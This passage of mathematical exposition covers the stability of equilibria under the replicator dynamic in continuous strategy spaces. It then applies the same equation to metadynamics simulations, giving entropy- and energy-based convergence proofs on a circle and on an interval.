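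The CSS condition is relevant when the strategies present fill an interval around 0, and the NIS condition when there may be gaps. For example, suppose b = 1.5 and the population uses only 0 and some other strategy r. Once nearly everyone uses r, r earns about 0.5r² while strategy 0 earns nothing, so 0 dies out. The population can't approach 0 through intermediate strategies because none are present.

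**Neighbourhood invader strategies.** Apart from borderline cases, an NIS satisfies the ESS inequality at every other population whose strategies all lie close to 0. From this, Cressman and colleagues could prove only that the equilibrium is a limit point. If the population stayed away from 0 in the weak topology, then by compactness 0 would earn at least some κ > 0 more than the average. By continuity, all strategies in a small interval around 0 would earn at least κ/2 more than the average, and their combined share would grow exponentially until it exceeded one, which is impossible. This argument does not rule out the population leaving the equilibrium and returning.

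They obtain full convergence when f(s, r) = f(r, s), because the average payoff is then a Lyapunov function. For general payoffs, Cressman had proved convergence for populations in which a positive share plays exactly 0. These are the populations with finite relative entropy from the equilibrium.

**Continuously stable strategies.** The proof for an interval of strategies repeatedly eliminates dominated strategies. If −2 < b < 2 and all strategies lie between −d and d, every strategy farther than |b|d/2 from 0 does worse than the strategy at that distance on the same side, whatever others do. Under the replicator dynamic, the share of a small neighbourhood of a dominated strategy shrinks exponentially relative to the share of a neighbourhood of the strategy that dominates it. Once the outer strategies have almost gone, the same reasoning applies to the remaining interval. With b = 1.5, each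 round leaves three quarters of the interval, so ten rounds leave less than 6% of the original.

With several traits, b becomes a matrix B and the conditions differ more. Normally distributed populations with variation in every direction converge if the eigenvalues of B − 2I have negative real parts. If B has rows (0, ¼) and (4, 0), the eigenvalues are −1 and −3, so these populations converge. But a population spread only along the line through 0 and (1, 1) behaves as if b were 2.125, and its mean moves away from the equilibrium. The CSS condition excludes this case by requiring z'(B − 2I)z < 0 for every nonzero z. Cressman and colleagues left open whether this condition guarantees convergence for populations that contain, along with each strategy, every strategy between it and 0.

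These results restrict all strategies to a small region. In the ordinary weak topology, a nearby population can contain a few individuals with very different strategies, who may have large effects on payoffs. Oechssler and Riedel show in *On the Dynamic Foundation of Evolutionary Stability in Continuous Models* that none of CSS, NIS and uninvadability then guarantees stability. They propose evolutionary robustness, which requires the ESS inequality to hold at every nearby population in the weak topology, and prove that it is sufficient for stability when f is symmetric.

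### Metadynamics on a circle

The same equation arises in molecular simulations, where a molecule can spend so long in one shape that the simulation never reaches the others. Metadynamics, which Alessandro Laio and Michele Parrinello introduced in 2002, tracks a slowly changing quantity s, such as an angle, and adds a small Gaussian hill of energy wherever the simulation has been. The hills add up to a bias V(s) that pushes the molecule towards values of s it has visited less.

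Badanin and Rogacheva (2026), in *Metadynamics and Replicator Equations*, study the limit in which the molecule adjusts instantly to the current bias. The density of s is then proportional to exp(−αV(s) − βW(s)), where W is the unknown free energy and α and β are positive constants. If the density becomes uniform, αV + βW is constant, and the accumulated bias reveals W. With G for a Gaussian hill of width σ, the density follows

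dp/dt = −αp(s) (U(s) − Ū), where U(s) = ∫ G(s − r) p(r) dr

and Ū is the average of U over the population. This is the replicator equation with payoff −αU(s), so a strategy earns less when many others are using strategies close to it. The free energy affects only the starting state.

If s is an angle, the strategies form a circle, whose length we can take to be one. Relative entropy from the uniform density is H = −∫ log p ds. Since ∫ U ds = 1, the derivative identity gives

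dH/dt = −α (∫∫ G(s − r) p(s) p(r) ds dr − 1).

Now write p as a sum of waves with coefficients p_m = ∫ p(s) e^(−2πims) ds. The coefficients of the Gaussian, wrapped around the circle, are exp(−2π²σ²m²), so the double integral is the sum of exp(−2π²σ²m²)|p_m|² over all integers m. The term for m = 0 is one and cancels, leaving

dH/dt = −α Σ exp(−2π²σ²m²) |p_m|², summed over m ≠ 0.

Every weight is positive, so H falls at every state except the uniform one. But the weights tend to zero as m grows, because the hills average out ripples much narrower than themselves. With σ = 0.1, the weight is about 0.82 at m = 1 and about 3 × 10^(−9) at m = 10. For the density 1 + ½ cos(2πms), H starts at 0.069 in both cases, but it falls at a rate of 0.10α when m = 1 and 3.3 × 10^(−10)α when m = 10.

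### Closing the gap in the entropy proof

In 2014 James Dama, Michele Parrinello and Gregory Voth used relative entropy to argue that metadynamics converges. Badanin and Rogacheva object that this applies a finite-dimensional method to an infinite-dimensional problem without showing that the solution stays in a compact set. The earlier argument for weak convergence does apply here, and it implies that each p_m tends to zero. It doesn't imply that ∫ |p − 1| ds tends to zero, because it allows the remaining variation to move to ever higher frequencies.

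Their proof adds a second measure of distance that gives high frequencies more weight. Let v be log p minus its average over the circle, so that H = log ∫ e^v ds. Its coefficients satisfy

dv_m/dt = −α exp(−2π²σ²m²) p_m for m ≠ 0.

For a fixed function w with average zero, define

D = ½ Σ |v_m − w_m|² / exp(−2π²σ²m²), summed over m ≠ 0.

Differentiating D cancels the Gaussian factor and leaves −α ∫ (p − 1)(v − w) ds. Since log ∫ e^v ds is a convex function of v with derivative p − 1, this is at most α(log ∫ e^w ds − H). Integrating, and using the fact that H never rises, gives

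H(t) ≤ log ∫ e^w ds + D(0)/(αt).

Setting w = 0 makes the first term vanish but usually makes D(0) infinite. Badanin and Rogacheva instead approximate the starting v by a sum q of waves with frequencies up to N and let w be the error. D(0) then contains only finitely many terms, so the second term of the bound tends to zero as t grows. The first term is small because w is small. Letting t and then N go to infinity shows that H tends to zero, and Pinsker's inequality gives convergence in the strong distance.

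Stronger kinds of convergence need a smoother starting bias and free energy:

| Starting bias and free energy | What tends to zero |
|---|---|
| continuous | the average deviation of p from 1 |
| continuously differentiable | the largest deviation |
| twice continuously differentiable | the largest deviation and the largest slope |

The extra derivative compensates for the slow decay of fine ripples. A sum of waves up to frequency N can have a peak about N times its average size, so the average deviation has to shrink faster than 1/N. By time t, the bound controls frequencies only up to roughly √(log t)/(πσ√2). With σ = 0.1 and α = 1, this limit is about 10 after a billion units of time. A small ripple with m = 20 would take about 10^34 units to decay.

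The free energy of alanine dipeptide, a standard test molecule, is smooth in its angles. But joining the ends of an interval to make a circle may create a kink in the free energy at the join, and then only the first row of the table may apply.

### Atoms on an interval

If s ranges over an interval from 0 to 1 whose ends aren't joined, the uniform density is no longer an equilibrium. Values near an end have neighbours on only one side, so they are less crowded. With σ = 0.1, a uniform density starts to rise at a rate of 0.42α at both ends and to fall at 0.08α in the middle. (Badanin and Rogacheva's formulas have it falling near one end and rising near the other, which can't be right because the problem is symmetric.)

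No positive continuous density is an equilibrium either, because it would have to make U constant on the interval. U extends to an analytic function on the whole line, so it would be constant there too, but it tends to zero far from the interval. Since U is analytic and not constant, it can equal its average at only finitely many points of the interval. Every rest point therefore consists of finitely many atoms, and H from any such state is infinite at every smooth density. The theorem of Shaiju and Bernhard doesn't apply.

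The function that replaces H is the interaction energy

E(P) = ½ ∫∫ G(s − r) P(ds) P(dr),

which measures how crowded the population is. Apart from a factor of −α, it is the potential of the game, and it falls at a rate of α times the variance of U across the population. E is finite at atoms and weakly continuous, so LaSalle's principle applies in the weak topology. But the principle shows only that the limit points are rest points, and there are infinitely many of these, including every state in which everyone uses the same strategy.

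Relative entropy narrows them down after all, if one measures it from a state Q that isn't the equilibrium. For every Q with finite relative entropy H_Q at the start,

E(P_t) ≤ E(Q) + H_Q(P_0)/(αt).

This is the earlier H_0/t bound for concave potential games. Spreading each atom of the lowest-energy state over a short interval barely changes its energy and, if the starting population uses every strategy, makes its relative entropy finite. The bound then implies that E(P_t) tends to its minimum. E is strictly convex because the Gaussian has positive Fourier coefficients, so only one state attains the minimum, and the population converges weakly to it.

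The limit always has atoms at both ends and is symmetric about the middle. Badanin and Rogacheva prove that it puts half the population at each end if σ > 1, and the equilibrium condition shows that this remains true down to about σ = 0.453. With σ = 0.4, the limit has 44.7% of the population at each end and 10.6% in the middle. Spreading these three atoms over intervals of width 0.01 gives a Q whose relative entropy from a uniform start is about 3.65.

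This is a failure for metadynamics, because the limit does not depend on the free energy. The difference between the highest and lowest values of the bias grows at least linearly in time, so the bias never converges. Atoms also appear on the circle if the starting population leaves out an arc, however short.

The energy argument needs the symmetry G(s − r) = G(r − s). A scheme called INTERVAL reduces the effects of the ends by letting the molecule move beyond them, where it still deposits hills but the bias doesn't act on it. This breaks the symmetry, because a hill at r then affects the value s differently from how a hill at s affects r. Badanin and Rogacheva leave open whether every solution converges in this case.
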